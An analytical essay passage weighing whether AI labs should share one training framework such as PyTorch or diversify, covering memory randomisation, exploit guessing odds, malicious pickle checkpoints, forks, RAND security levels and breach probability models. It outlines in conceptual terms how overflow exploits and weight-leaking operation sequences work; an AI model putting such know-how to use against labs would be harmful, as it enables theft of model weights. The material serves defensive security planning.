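A lab might train with PyTorch on GPUs and JAX on TPUs, with both clusters keeping their checkpoints in the same storage. An attacker who exploits a flaw in JAX can then alter a checkpoint that the PyTorch cluster later loads. If the lab used one framework, the attacker would have only one set of flaws to search. But the lab could also block this route, however many frameworks it used, by letting each cluster write only to its own files. Birman and Schneider recommended the same kind of remedy, least privilege, which gives each machine only the access it needs.

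A malicious release doesn't fit neatly into any of the three classes. It most resembles a trust attack, since labs install the package because they trust its publisher. But sharing a framework exposes more labs to the malicious release, while sharing software within an enclave gives attackers fewer ways in. Birman and Schneider were advising one organisation about its own computers, so their analysis supports a single framework within a lab better than one for the whole industry.

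Birman and Schneider advised the Air Force to go ahead with the monoculture, because they believed configuration errors were the largest source of vulnerability. They recommended then using artificial diversity against technology attacks and redesigning the networks so that machines trusted one another less. They also urged a quick move from Windows XP to Vista for its memory randomisation. In *The Monoculture Risk Put into Context* (2009), they called a monoculture combined with automated diversity "a very sensible defense".

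The premise depends on how common configuration attacks are. The workshop's participants had no data on this, though they suspected that the US National Security Agency did. In *CS5412*, a Cornell lecture given after Heartbleed, Birman (2014) still answered "nobody knows," and added that hackers reported standard passwords as a very common problem.

### How artificial diversity works

A running program keeps short-lived data in a region of memory called the stack. When one function calls another, the program also stores a return address there, which is the place in the code where the processor should continue afterwards. In the imaginary checkpoint loader, an oversized description overflows its reserved space on the stack and overwrites that address. The attacker puts instructions inside the description and replaces the return address with their location. When the function finishes, the processor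 jumps to the attacker's code.

Modern systems usually prevent data from running as code, so attackers often chain together fragments of the program's own instructions instead of injecting new ones. Both methods require knowing where things are in memory. If every copy of the program has the same layout, attackers can work this out on their own machine.

Memory-layout randomisation removes that knowledge. The operating system puts the stack and the program's libraries at unpredictable positions each time the program starts. Birman's lecture also describes a version that leaves gaps of random size between objects on the stack. The program still does the same work, but the attacker's address now leads to the wrong place. According to a finding presented at the 2007 workshop, the program then typically crashes after two to four instructions, which stops the attack.

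Linux already randomises the positions of PyTorch's compiled C++ libraries, so labs get this basic protection without doing anything. They could also build PyTorch from source with a compiler that shuffles the order of functions and variables differently for each lab. *Diversity as an Enabler for Cyber Resilience* (2019), from the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, argues that an attacker would then have to tailor an exploit to a particular variant, or steal a copy to study. Labs would run different machine code but keep the shared source code, with its testers and repairs, which is probably the most attractive version of the case for one framework.

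It does make crash reports harder for engineers to compare, because the programs have different layouts. Birman and Schneider listed debugging and code sharing among the obstacles to wider use. A lab might have to reproduce each crash on the standard build before asking for outside help, which would reduce the advantage Raymond described.

Applying the technique to GPU code is more speculative, since the workshop concerned desktop computers. A GPU has its own memory, which the operating system doesn't rearrange when it randomises the main program's layout. PyTorch usually gets large blocks of this memory from the driver and divides them among many arrays. If a kernel writes past the end of one array, it may damage the next without causing a crash, because the whole block is marked as in use. Random gaps between arrays would make it harder for an attacker to target particular weights, but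 they would use up scarce memory, and a stray write could still damage something. Compilers such as Inductor and Triton could also vary the kernels they generate, but they would have to keep the order of additions the same, because computers round each intermediate result and a new order can slightly change the answer.

### What randomisation leaves open

An attacker can guess the position. If the operating system chooses among 2ᵇ equally likely positions, each guess has a 1 in 2ᵇ chance of being right. Birman warned that a few hundred tries might be enough if nobody noticed the crashes, which is about right for b = 8, or 256 positions.

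A large cluster gives an attacker many guesses at once. If each of 10,000 machines has its own random memory layout with 256 possible positions, sending the same exploit to all of them would compromise about 39. In a cluster whose machines trust one another, one compromised machine is enough to reach the rest. With 28 bits of randomness, a common setting for libraries on 64-bit Linux, the chance of compromising at least one machine drops to about 1 in 27,000. A second flaw that reveals memory contents, as Heartbleed did, could give away the layout and make guessing unnecessary.

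An attacker's wrong guesses cause crashes, so randomisation turns some break-ins into outages. Birman and Schneider worried about this because the Air Force needs its systems most during combat. Labs are better placed to accept outages, because engineers can restart a training job from a checkpoint but can't undo a theft of the weights. An attacker could still keep interrupting the job, since it often stops when one machine drops out.

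*N-Variant Systems* describes automated diversity that doesn't depend on keeping memory layouts secret. A lab could run two copies of a program on the same input, with no memory address valid in both. An attack that relies on a fixed address might work in one copy, but it would make the other fail, and a monitor could then stop both. Few labs would double their training costs for this protection, but a lab might use it when opening checkpoints from outside sources.

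Even perfect randomisation would protect only part of the stack. The methods discussed in 2007 didn't cover interpreted languages, and labs write much of their training code in Python. A malicious pickle checkpoint calls Python functions by name, so it works regardless of where those functions are in memory.

Logical errors and planted code also survive, because the program still does what somebody wrote it to do. Birman's example was the 1988 internet worm, which got into some machines through a debugging feature that the developer of the mail program sendmail had included on purpose.

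Locasto, Sidiroglou and Keromytis treat uniformity as an asset in *Application Communities*. In their scheme, separate copies of the same program monitor for flaws and attacks, alert one another, and can divide the work of checking. If full checking slowed a program by 50 per cent, 1,000 copies splitting the work evenly would each slow down by only 0.05 per cent.

The scheme would suit a training cluster, where one company owns thousands of identical machines. Competing labs would have more reason to distrust one another's warnings. Birman's lecture describes a Microsoft project that dealt with this problem by including with each warning an input that triggers the flaw, so the recipient can test that input on an isolated machine before acting. This would work well for an exploit that crashes the loader, but it would do little about a backdoor that nobody has recognised as an attack.

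### Attackers adapt

Critics of monoculture can accept that it prevents configuration attacks but doubt that the benefit will last. Attackers who can no longer find an open port or a standard password will look for flaws in the shared code, so past attacks are a poor guide to future ones. Birman and Schneider predicted this themselves, noting that a hostile state is unlikely to use a subtle method while an obvious one still works.

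The reply is strongest when attackers are well funded. Configuration mistakes let an intruder get in without finding a flaw in the framework and writing an exploit for it. Once labs fix those mistakes, many criminals may give up, which is a gain. But a state has the resources to find a flaw and write the exploit, and a shared framework lets it use the same exploit against several labs.

Birman and Schneider proposed putting the other defences in place before attackers changed their methods. They warned that without automated diversity and network monitoring, the Air Force's plan carried "a serious risk". The Air Force could decide on all of these measures together. But labs may converge on PyTorch simply because it is convenient, and nobody is responsible for making sure they also adopt the other defences.

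## The case for several frameworks or in-house software

A lab can become less dependent on PyTorch without its competitors' agreement. It has several options between installing the standard package and writing a complete replacement.

### Five degrees of independence

The smallest step is to build from source. Engineers copy a chosen revision of PyTorch's public code and compile it on the lab's own machines instead of installing the finished package from PyPI. The TanStack attackers published malicious packages without changing the project's source files, so a company that built TanStack from those files on clean machines would have avoided the malware.

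A lab with a private fork modifies the code and decides which later upstream changes to accept. A lab can instead write its own training layer, the software that divides a model among chips, schedules their communication and saves checkpoints. It then uses PyTorch only as a tensor library, to store arrays of numbers (tensors), run operations on them and compute gradients.

A company with many engineers can maintain a second public framework, as Google does with JAX. The most independent option is to write a whole framework, including the kernels and the code that derives gradients. The last column of the table is a rough judgement because labs rarely publish staffing figures.

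| Approach | Exposure it removes | What stays shared | Cost in staff and speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build upstream source | Malicious packages that differ from the public source; optional features left out of the build | Every flaw or malicious change in the source itself; vendor libraries | A few engineers; slightly slower updates |
| Private fork | Upstream changes the lab rejects; any feature it deletes | All the code it keeps; vendor libraries | A permanent team to merge and test changes |
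| Own training layer | Flaws in public software for splitting up and saving models | The tensor library; any kernels the lab hasn't replaced; vendor libraries | Probably dozens of specialists; often faster training on the lab's own cluster |
| Second public framework | Flaws and malicious releases specific to the first framework | Compilers, drivers and Python packages common to both; the second framework's own flaws, with its other users | Probably hundreds of engineers to maintain it; a long conversion for a lab that switches |
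| Whole framework | Flaws and malicious releases in every public framework | Drivers, chips, operating system, general-purpose compilers | A large team and a long wait before first use; possibly the fastest training |

### What developers have built

DeepSeek's engineers wrote a training framework, HAI-LLM, "from the ground up", according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). Their stated aim was efficiency. They trained V3 on 2,048 NVIDIA GPUs, and moving data between machines took about as long as the computation, so they designed a schedule that does both at once and wrote communication kernels to suit the cluster's network.

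HAI-LLM seems closer to an in-house training layer than to a whole framework. DeepSeek built its next model's training software on the same foundation, and *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes using TorchFX, a PyTorch component, to trace the model's operations. The new design would have needed hundreds of small PyTorch operations, but DeepSeek's engineers replaced most of them with fused kernels, each of which does the work of several operations. They also replaced NVIDIA's cuBLAS with their own matrix library, DeepGEMM.

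DeepSeek is now less exposed to flaws in PyTorch's operations and in a closed-source NVIDIA library. It would still be exposed to a malicious PyTorch release, whose code could run as soon as a training script imported PyTorch. The fused kernels also replace some of DeepSeek's dependence on PyTorch with dependence on TileLang, an open-source language with a much smaller community and fewer people testing it.

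Poolside, which makes AI models for programming, considered both adapting a large open-source framework and writing everything itself. Poolside's *Titan* describes the compromise, a codebase called Monster that combines PyTorch, forks of lower-level libraries such as NCCL, and the company's own kernels. Poolside had few GPUs at the time and wanted to try models of different sizes without hitting memory limits.

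A new training framework can still rely on widely shared software. PyTorch's *Miles* (2026) introduces an open-source framework from the company RadixArk for reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which the model produces answers and learns from their scores. The framework combines PyTorch, NVIDIA's Megatron-LM, Ray, SGLang and NCCL. A lab that built an in-house framework from the same parts could still share all five projects with its competitors.

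Google is the clearest example of a company with a second public framework, JAX. It recommends JAX and Pathways to developers for their performance, scale and automatic recovery from faults. Because Google also makes the compiler and the chips, a PyTorch flaw has little chance of reaching a Gemini training run. But because JAX is public, other users, including Anthropic, are exposed to the same JAX flaws as Google.

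SpaceX, which now owns xAI, has attempted the most. Tesla North's *SpaceX Ditches Python* (2026) reported in May that Elon Musk had announced a nearly finished training platform written in C, with a little C++, for a cluster of 220,000 NVIDIA chips. Musk's reason was to use the hardware efficiently. Avoiding Python would also remove a lot of code that outsiders can tamper with, including the packages that a Python program imports. But C doesn't stop a program from writing past the end of an array, the kind of mistake that lets an attacker take over a machine with an oversized checkpoint description. Choosing C isn't a security measure in itself, though a small, disciplined team might still end up with more secure software.

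These developers emphasise speed, memory use, scale and, in DeepSeek's case, reproducible results more than defence against attack. Any gain in security is therefore largely a by-product, and a lab may readily give up some of it. DeepSeek, for instance, publishes DeepGEMM, so attackers can study that part of its stack.

The work is also taking less time. Meta uses language models to write candidate kernels, tests them automatically and saves the good ones to guide later attempts. The newsletter Import AI (2026) reported that this cut development time "from weeks to hours" and that some kernels ran up to 17 times faster than existing PyTorch versions. Even without such help, the largest labs could find it harder to recruit a hundred engineers who can do the work, and wait for them to finish, than to pay them. Employing them for a year at an assumed $1 million each would cost about as much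 as running a 100,000-chip cluster for three weeks at two dollars per chip-hour.

### What a lab gains by controlling its code

Suppose an attacker gets a malicious change into PyTorch's public source. A lab that installs each new release will run the change unless somebody notices it first. A lab with a private fork runs it only if its own engineers merge it, and a lab with its own framework never receives it. To compromise that last lab, the attacker would have to deceive or bribe someone inside it or break into its code repository, and then start again for the next lab.

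The lab can also delete code it doesn't need. A public framework has to serve students, phone developers and researchers with ten-year-old checkpoints, while a lab may train one family of models on two kinds of chip. If the lab saves all its checkpoints in a format that holds only numbers, its engineers can remove the pickle loader. Flaws in the loader, including undiscovered ones, are then harmless to that lab. Some frameworks make code easier to remove. Google Cloud describes JAX as a narrow core surrounded by loosely connected components, so a lab can leave out much of the stack without changing the core.

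Private code is also harder to study. Attackers can download PyTorch and search it for months without alerting anyone, but they have to steal an in-house framework before they can search it. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the US research organisation RAND, notes that states put substantial resources into finding flaws in widely used software because they can reuse them. Researchers reported 21 high-severity flaws in OpenSSL in nine years, and RAND expects capable attackers to hold several unreported ones at any time. A flaw in one lab's private code can be used only against that lab.

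However, in-house code may not stay secret. Attackers copied all of Grafana Labs' private repositories with one stolen credential. AI labs already have a commercial reason to guard their training code, because it contains methods that competitors want. A thief may take the code for those methods and find its flaws afterwards. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) points out that such methods are hard to protect because they are scattered across source code, documents, conversations and people's heads.

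The remaining advantage is that a lab with two implementations can compare their results. This is called differential testing, and it helps with the hardest fault to notice, a result that looks valid but is slightly wrong. DeepSeek found such a fault while developing V3. The matrix units on its NVIDIA chips kept only about 14 bits of precision when they added up products in FP8, an 8-bit number format. In a test that added 4,096 products in each sum, the error reached nearly 2 per cent. A few frameworks accepted this limited precision by default. DeepSeek's kernels instead move the running total to more precise 32-bit registers after every 128 products.

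Anyone could have run the same test on a public framework, so the discovery didn't strictly require in-house software. But engineers who write their own kernel have to decide how it should add numbers, a decision they can easily skip when they call someone else's.

Two correct programs can give different results if they add the same numbers in a different order, which makes them harder to compare. On a machine that keeps three significant digits, adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. If the machine adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and the total rounds to 101. Training involves enormous numbers of such additions, so a lab must either tolerate small differences, which might hide a real error, or make both programs add in the same order.

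DeepSeek chose the same order. Its engineers matched TileLang's rules for simplifying arithmetic to those of NVIDIA's compiler, so that a TileLang kernel's output could match a hand-written version's bit for bit. They also removed a source of randomness inside the chip. Normally, processing units add their results to one shared total in whatever order they finish. In V4, each unit has its own total, and a later step combines the totals in a fixed order. When the output is exactly repeatable, even a one-bit difference is evidence that something has changed.

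A lab could repeat only a sample of its training steps in the second implementation. If that implementation were ten times slower and the lab repeated one step in every 1,000, the check would add about 1 per cent to its computing bill. It would soon expose a mistake that affects every step, but would probably miss sabotage confined to a single step. It would also miss any mistake that the two implementations share, and shared mistakes are more likely when the same engineers wrote both.

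### What official and expert guidance recommends

RAND based its advice on interviews with more than 30 specialists and organised it into five security levels. Security Level 1 (SL1) is the least demanding, and SL5 is meant to withstand most top-priority operations by the most capable states.

At the two lowest levels, RAND thinks most organisations should rely on existing infrastructure without modifying it, because their changes are more likely to create new vulnerabilities than to fix known ones. This advice is about login systems, but the reasoning would apply equally to a small company that wanted to rewrite PyTorch.

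RAND's advice gets stricter as the expected attacker becomes more capable. At SL3, any code with access to the weights, which includes any training framework, should contain as little outside code as possible, all of it well established and highly trusted. At SL4, only applications that have passed a thorough security review should run on sensitive machines, unless there is an important business need. RAND expects popular machine-learning platforms to fail a strict review because they have so many dependencies, and thinks that securing them or building an alternative would take a very significant effort. At SL5, all software should come from the lab itself or from an extremely reliable source, such as a country's national security agencies.

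So RAND supports in-house software for labs that face the most capable states, and public software for almost everyone else. Its experts disagreed most about the top two levels. Some thought SL3 was enough against any attacker, while others doubted that any system could seriously hinder the most capable attackers. RAND limited its study to theft of the weights, so it didn't examine whether a private framework would produce more wrong results than a public one. That is a large omission for a lab deciding what to train with.

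The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that includes security staff from several labs, is turning the highest level into a detailed standard. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a preliminary draft, adapts a US government catalogue of security controls. One control calls for diverse technology within a system, and the draft applies it to network encryptors, the devices that scramble traffic between a lab's sites. Each connection must have at least two encryptors in series, from different suppliers.

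Diversity is easier to recommend for encryptors than for frameworks because an attacker has to defeat both encryptors to read the traffic. If each has an independent 10 per cent chance of failing against an attacker, both fail only 1 per cent of the time. A lab that trains some models with PyTorch and others with JAX gives the attacker a choice of targets, which raises the risk. Comparing the two frameworks' results on the same computation is closer to the encryptor arrangement, because a wrong answer has to appear in both to escape notice. Such a comparison doesn't help against theft, since malicious code in either framework could copy the weights.

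The catalogue also warns that diversity adds complexity, which can lead to mistakes and unauthorised configurations. Elsewhere, the draft calls for several suppliers of critical components where feasible, and for custom development where the supply-chain risk is unacceptable. These passages could cover training frameworks, but the draft doesn't mention them specifically.

The draft by Thiergart and colleagues also gives labs a direct security reason to write their own kernels. They want the chips that hold the weights to run only approved, signed code. Approving each operation separately isn't enough, because an attacker might combine individually harmless operations into a sequence that leaks data. For example, one operation could copy part of the weights into a temporary array, and another could return that array as though it were the model's output. The draft suggests allowing only fused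 kernels that the lab has checked, both singly and in combination. DeepSeek replaced hundreds of small operations with fused kernels for speed, so making a stack faster may sometimes also make it easier to secure.

Governments have been more cautious. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) issued supply-chain guidance with agencies from seven other countries, including the US National Security Agency, and updated it in March 2026. For AI software, which includes development frameworks, the guidance recommends checking signatures, scanning for malware, keeping an inventory of components, limiting permissions and installing security updates. It also suggests training several models on different data and comparing them, because a poisoned model may behave differently from the others, but it doesn't suggest doing the same with frameworks.

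An earlier set of international guidelines came somewhat closer. According to SC Media, it advised developers to weigh the risks of outside components against those of producing their own, and to be ready to switch to "alternate solutions for mission-critical systems" if a supplier fell short. A lab could do this by keeping a tested JAX version of its training program in reserve. If PyTorch's publishers lost control of their release process, the lab could continue working while others investigated. This is a modest form of diversification, since the reserve version limits the delay but doesn't prevent the initial break-in.

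### Lost testers, drifting forks and few alternatives

The most obvious drawback of private code is that outsiders stop testing it. Whether a lab's own staff and tools can make up for this depends on how much useful scrutiny the public code receives. The loss also varies considerably among the five approaches. A lab that builds PyTorch from source keeps every outside tester. A lab that writes its own training layer keeps them for the tensor library but loses them for the code that splits work across thousands of chips, which few outsiders could have tested at full scale anyway. A lab that writes a whole private framework also loses outside testing of ordinary operations, where having many testers helps most.

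Forks have a different problem. Their maintainers must keep up with changes to the original, work that Argonne National Laboratory's *Pretraining LLMs* (2026) calls the "fork tax". Argonne, a US government research centre, keeps a fork of torchtitan, PyTorch's software for training large models, so that it can use Intel chips. Its engineers merged upstream changes 46 times in seven weeks. After each merge they ran 50 training steps and compared the loss, the size of the gradient and the peak memory use with a saved baseline. If anything differed, even in the last bit, they searched for the change responsible and fixed the problem. Testing the midpoint of the remaining changes each time narrows 64 changes to one in about six tests.

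This test is good at catching accidental changes in the arithmetic. It would do little to catch malware that steals passwords, because copying credentials doesn't require changing any gradients. Malicious code that waited until step 51 would also pass. A fork that merges every day therefore receives malicious changes almost as quickly as the public does, unless somebody also reads the code. Merging less often delays both malicious changes and genuine fixes, as pinning does. Unlike pinning, a fork lets a lab remove or rewrite code, and a lab that does little of either may gain nothing from the work of maintaining one.

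A lab that wants to leave PyTorch without writing its own software has few alternatives. Bradner (2004) made this point about operating systems in *Just how is this news?*, a column for the trade paper Network World that called warnings about monoculture "accurate but irrelevant". He accepted that an organisation with ten unrelated suppliers might have only about 10 per cent of its machines at risk from a new virus. But he thought it would be nearly impossible to find more than three suppliers, and he didn't expect companies to abandon Microsoft in large numbers. If they did, he thought, the alternative would become a more attractive target.

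His point about numbers still applies to public frameworks, since a lab training a very large model has essentially two established choices. It is less convincing for in-house software. An office buying computers in 2004 couldn't write its own operating system, but DeepSeek has replaced a large part of its stack, and SpaceX says it has replaced nearly all of its own.

Bradner's remark about targets also needs adjusting for the attacker's aim. A rare framework gives some protection against criminals who want as many victims as possible, because they will attack widely used ones. It is unlikely to deter a state that wants one lab's weights, since the state will attack whatever that lab uses.

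Labs have the least choice at the bottom of the software stack. They can write their own kernels and even their own gradient code, but those that train on NVIDIA's chips still need NVIDIA's driver and firmware. A flaw in either could affect a PyTorch user, DeepSeek and SpaceX's C program at the same time.

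## Whether one breach or many at once does more harm

If five labs each replaced PyTorch with a different framework, attackers would have five frameworks to search for flaws instead of one, but each flaw would expose only one lab. A breach somewhere would become more likely, and a breach of every lab at once much less likely. A small probability model shows roughly how large these changes are, though its numbers are all illustrative and useful only for comparing arrangements.

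### Five labs, with one framework or five

Suppose each framework has a 10 per cent chance, in any year, of containing a flaw that an attacker finds and can use, and that such a flaw always lets the attacker into every lab that runs the framework.

With one shared framework, there is no breach in 90 per cent of years, and in the other 10 per cent the attacker gets into all five labs. The chance that at least one lab is breached is therefore the same as the chance that all five are.

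With five separate frameworks, a year passes without a breach only if all five hold. If they fail independently, the chance of that is 0.9⁵, or 59 per cent, so the chance of at least one breach is

1 − 0.9⁵ = 41 per cent

If each of the five labs independently has a 10 per cent chance of a breach each year, the chance that all five are breached in the same year is 0.1⁵, or 0.001 per cent. Most years with a breach involve only one lab (33 per cent of all years) or two (7 per cent). Independence is a strong assumption, and *Software Diversity for Improved Network Security* presents a model without it, in which different products can contain the same flaw.

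Both arrangements average 0.5 breaches a year, or about 50 over a century. With a shared framework, they come in about ten batches of five, while with separate frameworks they fall in about 41 of the 100 years. So anyone who prefers one arrangement has to believe either that it changes the 10 per cent annual risk per framework, or that five breaches in one year do a different amount of harm from five in different years.

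In practice, the labs are somewhere in between. If three labs used PyTorch and two used JAX, the chance of at least one breach would be 19 per cent, and the chance that all five labs would be breached would be 1 per cent.

### Weaker frameworks and better-protected labs

If losing outside testers doubled each separate framework's chance of having a usable flaw to 20 per cent, the chance of at least one breach would rise to 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67 per cent, and the average number of breaches would double to one a year. The chance of a breach of all five would still be only 0.032 per cent.

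How good would separate frameworks have to be to match the shared one on the chance of at least one breach? Let q be the yearly chance of a usable flaw in each. The two arrangements are equal when

1 − (1 − q)⁵ = 0.1

which gives q = 1 − 0.9^(1/5), or about 2.1 per cent. Each lab's own framework would have to be nearly five times less likely than PyTorch to have a usable flaw. It is hard to see a lab achieving that through better programming alone, although it might get some of the way because fewer attackers study its code.

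In *Quantifying Cybersecurity Effectiveness of Software Diversity*, Chen, Garcia-Lebron and colleagues (2021) also found that the effect of diversity depends on the quality of the software added. They simulated an attack on an office network of 2,003 computers by an attacker who had an exploit for every flaw. When all the computers ran an operating system with a 20 per cent chance of being vulnerable, the attacker ended up controlling 37 per cent of the applications. When about half of them ran a different system with a 40 per cent chance, the figure rose to 45 per cent. Adding a better browser lowered the figure slightly, from 40.8 to 38.9 per cent.

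In both experiments, the mixed network's result fell between those of the two uniform networks. This is expected, because Chen and colleagues measured the average share of software under the attacker's control over 100 runs. Like the figure of 0.5 breaches a year, this average doesn't show whether the losses happened at the same time. The simulation is good evidence that a bad second product makes things worse, but it can't show whether diversity prevents a simultaneous failure.

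The model so far also treats every usable flaw as a breach. Suppose instead that the labs' other defences stop most attacks, so that a flaw leads to a breach at any given lab only 30 per cent of the time. With a shared framework, the chance of at least one breach is now

0.1 × (1 − 0.7⁵) = 8.3 per cent

With separate frameworks, each lab has a 3 per cent chance of a breach, so the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.97⁵, or 14.1 per cent. The shared framework still does better, but by much less than before. The break-even point for separate frameworks rises from 2.1 to 5.7 per cent, which makes it easier to reach.

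| Assumption | Arrangement | At least one breach | All five labs | Average breaches a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every usable flaw leads to a breach | Shared | 10% | 10% | 0.5 |
| Every usable flaw leads to a breach | Separate | 41% | 0.001% | 0.5 |
| Separate frameworks twice as likely to be flawed | Separate | 67% | 0.032% | 1.0 |
| A flaw leads to a breach 30% of the time | Shared | 8.3% | 0.024% | 0.15 |
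| A flaw leads to a breach 30% of the time | Separate | 14.1% | Under 0.00001% | 0.15 |

The chance that a shared flaw leads to a breach at all five labs changes most, falling from 10 per cent a year to about 0.025 per cent. A lab that isolates its cluster well therefore does a lot to prevent an industry-wide disaster, even if it only means to protect itself. But this result holds only if the labs' defences also fail independently. If all five rented machines from the same cloud company with the same unsafe default setting, an attacker who got past one lab's defences would get past all of them, and the chance of five breaches would be 3 per cent a year.

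Nobody has a good estimate of that 30 per cent. The tainted LiteLLM release of October 2026 was on PyPI for about two hours and was downloaded about 49,000 times, according to Martin (2026), in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*. The attacker was trying out stolen cloud credentials within about four and a half hours of uploading it. Days later, no affected organisation had publicly confirmed a breach. Neither the download count nor the lack of confirmed breaches is much use for the model, because automated build machines can download the same package many times and victims often prefer to keep quiet.

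The figure also depends on the type of harm. In the TanStack attack, OpenAI's defences failed to protect some credentials but seem to have protected its models, and the company found no sign that anyone later used the credentials. A lab might sensibly assume a figure of 90 per cent for losing some password and 5 per cent for losing a model.

### When harm grows faster than the number of labs

Let H(n) be the harm done when n labs are breached in the same year. With a shared framework, the average yearly harm is 0.1 × H(5). With separate frameworks, it is the sum, over every n, of the chance of n breaches times H(n).

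If twice as many breaches do twice as much harm, the average harm is the same with shared or separate frameworks. If later breaches add little harm to the first, the shared framework is better, because it bunches breaches into a few years. If each further breach does more harm than the one before, separate frameworks are better. These results follow from Jensen's inequality.

The table shows the result for four ways harm might grow. For a shared framework with a 10 per cent chance of a usable flaw, the last column gives the highest chance that each separate framework could have without doing worse.

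| How harm grows | Average harm, shared | Average harm, separate | Break-even flaw chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the first breach counts | 0.1 | 0.41 | 2.1% |
| In proportion to the number of labs | 0.5 | 0.5 | 10% |
| With the square of the number of labs | 2.5 | 0.7 | 25% |
| Only a breach of all five counts | 0.1 | 0.00001 | 63% |

The units differ between rows, so values can only be compared within a row. The values in the break-even column vary widely. If only the first breach counts, a lab's own framework has to be far safer than PyTorch to break even. If harm grows with the square of the number of simultaneous breaches, the lab's framework can be two and a half times as likely as PyTorch to have a usable flaw and still break even. Two people could therefore agree on how well PyTorch's testers work and still disagree about whether labs should share it, because they have different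 harms in mind.

When harm grows with the square of the number of labs breached, a second framework also reduces harm more than Schneier's remark about two varieties of potato suggests. With three labs on one framework and two on the other, the average harm is 1.42, and the reduction is 60 per cent of what five separate frameworks would bring.

Economists have a reason to expect harm inside a single company to grow faster than the number of machines that fail. *On Software Diversification, Correlated Failures and Risk Management*, a working paper by Chen, Kataria and Krishnan, models a company's network in which machines that share a flaw fail together and simultaneous failures take longer to repair. The average loss is therefore higher when all the machines run the same software. Even a company that cares only about its average loss would gain from variety, whereas diversifying in insurance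 and investment leaves the average loss unchanged and so appeals only to people who dislike risk.

Many breaches at once can do more harm than the same number spread out, because clusters have to wait for repair. Suppose a company has one repair crew, which needs a day to fix each cluster. If five clusters fail in five different months, the company loses five cluster-days. If all five fail on the same morning, they are down for one, two, three, four and five days, a total of 15 cluster-days.

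Chen, Kataria and Krishnan studied downtime from attacks on known flaws in one company's network. Their model is a better guide to a lab with several clusters than to the industry, where competing labs each have their own repair crew. If five labs share a framework, one upstream fix can serve all of them, so five simultaneous failures might even take less work to repair than five unrelated ones.

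In *A Predator Prey Approach to Diversity Based Defenses in Heterogeneous Networks* (2004), Gorman, Kulkarni and colleagues looked for a threshold beyond which damage suddenly increases. They simulated a network of 12,000 machines in which a few machines have very many connections and most have few, as on the internet. They made 1 per cent of the machines a vulnerable "species", released an attack that could infect only that species, and counted how many machines lost their connections. They repeated this with 2 per cent, 3 per cent and so on.

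When the vulnerable machines were chosen at random, the number of disconnected machines rose steadily until vulnerable machines made up 43 per cent of the network, then jumped. When the best-connected machines were chosen first, the network broke down at around 17 per cent. Both figures are below the 50 per cent cap that the 2003 report on Windows proposed. In each case, some machines that the attack couldn't infect were also cut off, because they had depended on infected ones to reach the rest of the network.

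Gorman and colleagues warned against treating the results as precise figures, since a different network or attack could give very different ones. Labs' training clusters also don't carry one another's traffic, so the loss of two labs wouldn't cut off a third. The closest equivalent to a well-connected machine is a service that many labs rely on, such as PyPI, GitHub or a large cloud company. Geer, Jardine and Leverett similarly argue in *On market concentration and cybersecurity risk* that risk moves towards the major hubs as the internet becomes more concentrated. They recommend diversifying systems and suppliers, pricing concentration into insurance, and deliberately not connecting critical systems to everything else.

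### Where attackers put their effort

In the model so far, a framework has the same 10 per cent chance of a usable flaw whether it has one user or five. But attackers have good reason to work harder on a framework with five users. Allodi, Massacci and Williams (2021), in *The Work-Averse Cyberattacker Model*, argue that writing an exploit takes a lot of work up front, so attackers put off writing new ones. Their model, which they tested against two million attack signatures, predicts that mass attackers will prefer to exploit only one flaw per software version. Such an attacker wants that flaw to work on as many targets as possible.

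Arce (2026), in *Cybersecurity and Market Share in Digital Ecosystems with Network Externalities*, goes further by modelling how users, product owners and hackers respond to one another. Two products compete for users, who benefit when others choose the same product. Each owner decides how intensively to defend their product, and hackers decide which product to attack. Better defence brings in more users, but hackers prefer the larger product however well it is defended, because more users let them work on a larger scale. Improving a product's security can therefore attract more attacks.

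In Arce's model, a larger user base also gives the owner a reason to defend the product more, provided that enough of the attackers are aiming at it. The condition is

τ > c / 2v

where τ is the share of attackers who target the product, c is the cost of defending it and v is the owner's loss from a breach. If defence costs $10 million and a breach costs $100 million, the owner has this reason once more than 5 per cent of attackers choose the product.

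This may describe Microsoft better than PyTorch. Microsoft loses customers and reputation when its software is insecure, but if an attacker uses a flaw in PyTorch to steal a model, the lab bears the loss. The PyTorch Foundation's v is small by comparison. Labs could make up the difference by paying for security work upstream, though each has some incentive to let the others pay. Arce also assumes hackers want money, which leaves out many of the attackers labs worry about most.

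How attackers divide their effort can change the comparison a great deal. Suppose they have a fixed five units of effort, each with the same independent chance of producing a usable flaw. They can spend all five on a shared framework, or one on each of five separate frameworks. If five units give a 10 per cent chance of a flaw in the shared framework, one unit gives a chance of 1 − 0.9^(1/5), or 2.1 per cent, the same figure as in the break-even calculation. The chance of at least one breach is then 10 per cent in both arrangements, but the average number of breaches is 0.5 a year with a shared framework and about 0.1 with separate ones.

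If attackers did divide their effort this way, the shared framework would lose its advantage even for harms where only the first breach matters. It would regain some of that advantage if the separate frameworks were easier to attack. If each unit of effort were twice as likely to succeed against them, the chance of at least one breach would be 19 per cent, though the average would still be only 0.2 breaches a year.

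Assuming an even split probably overstates the benefit of separate frameworks. The assumption is plausible for criminals, but the original 10 per cent is a better starting point for a state that wants one particular lab's weights. Attackers who find frameworks less rewarding could also turn to something else the labs share. After the TanStack attack, OpenAI wrote that attackers increasingly target "shared software dependencies and development tooling rather than any single company". Five labs with five different frameworks would still share many of these dependencies and tools.

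Variety might also make attackers easier to notice. Sean Gorman, who led the 2004 simulations, asked members of NANOG, a mailing list for people who run networks, whether diversity was a realistic defence. One member replied that an attacker with a Windows exploit had an 86 per cent chance of hitting a suitable target. If ten products each had a tenth of the market and their users hid which one they ran, an exploit would fail nine times out of ten, and each failure could set off an alarm. The same member thought such a market was unrealistic because of "vendor lock in". Labs would benefit less from variety because they often publish the names of their frameworks. An attacker who had read Google's model cards would know not to try a PyTorch exploit on Gemini's training cluster.

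### One lab with two frameworks

A single lab that runs two frameworks on machines holding the weights faces the 19 per cent yearly risk of theft calculated earlier, because a flaw in either framework is enough to expose them. But if the lab compares the two frameworks' results, the chance that a wrong answer escapes notice is 0.1², or 1 per cent. The true chance is a little lower, because both frameworks must also produce the same wrong answer.

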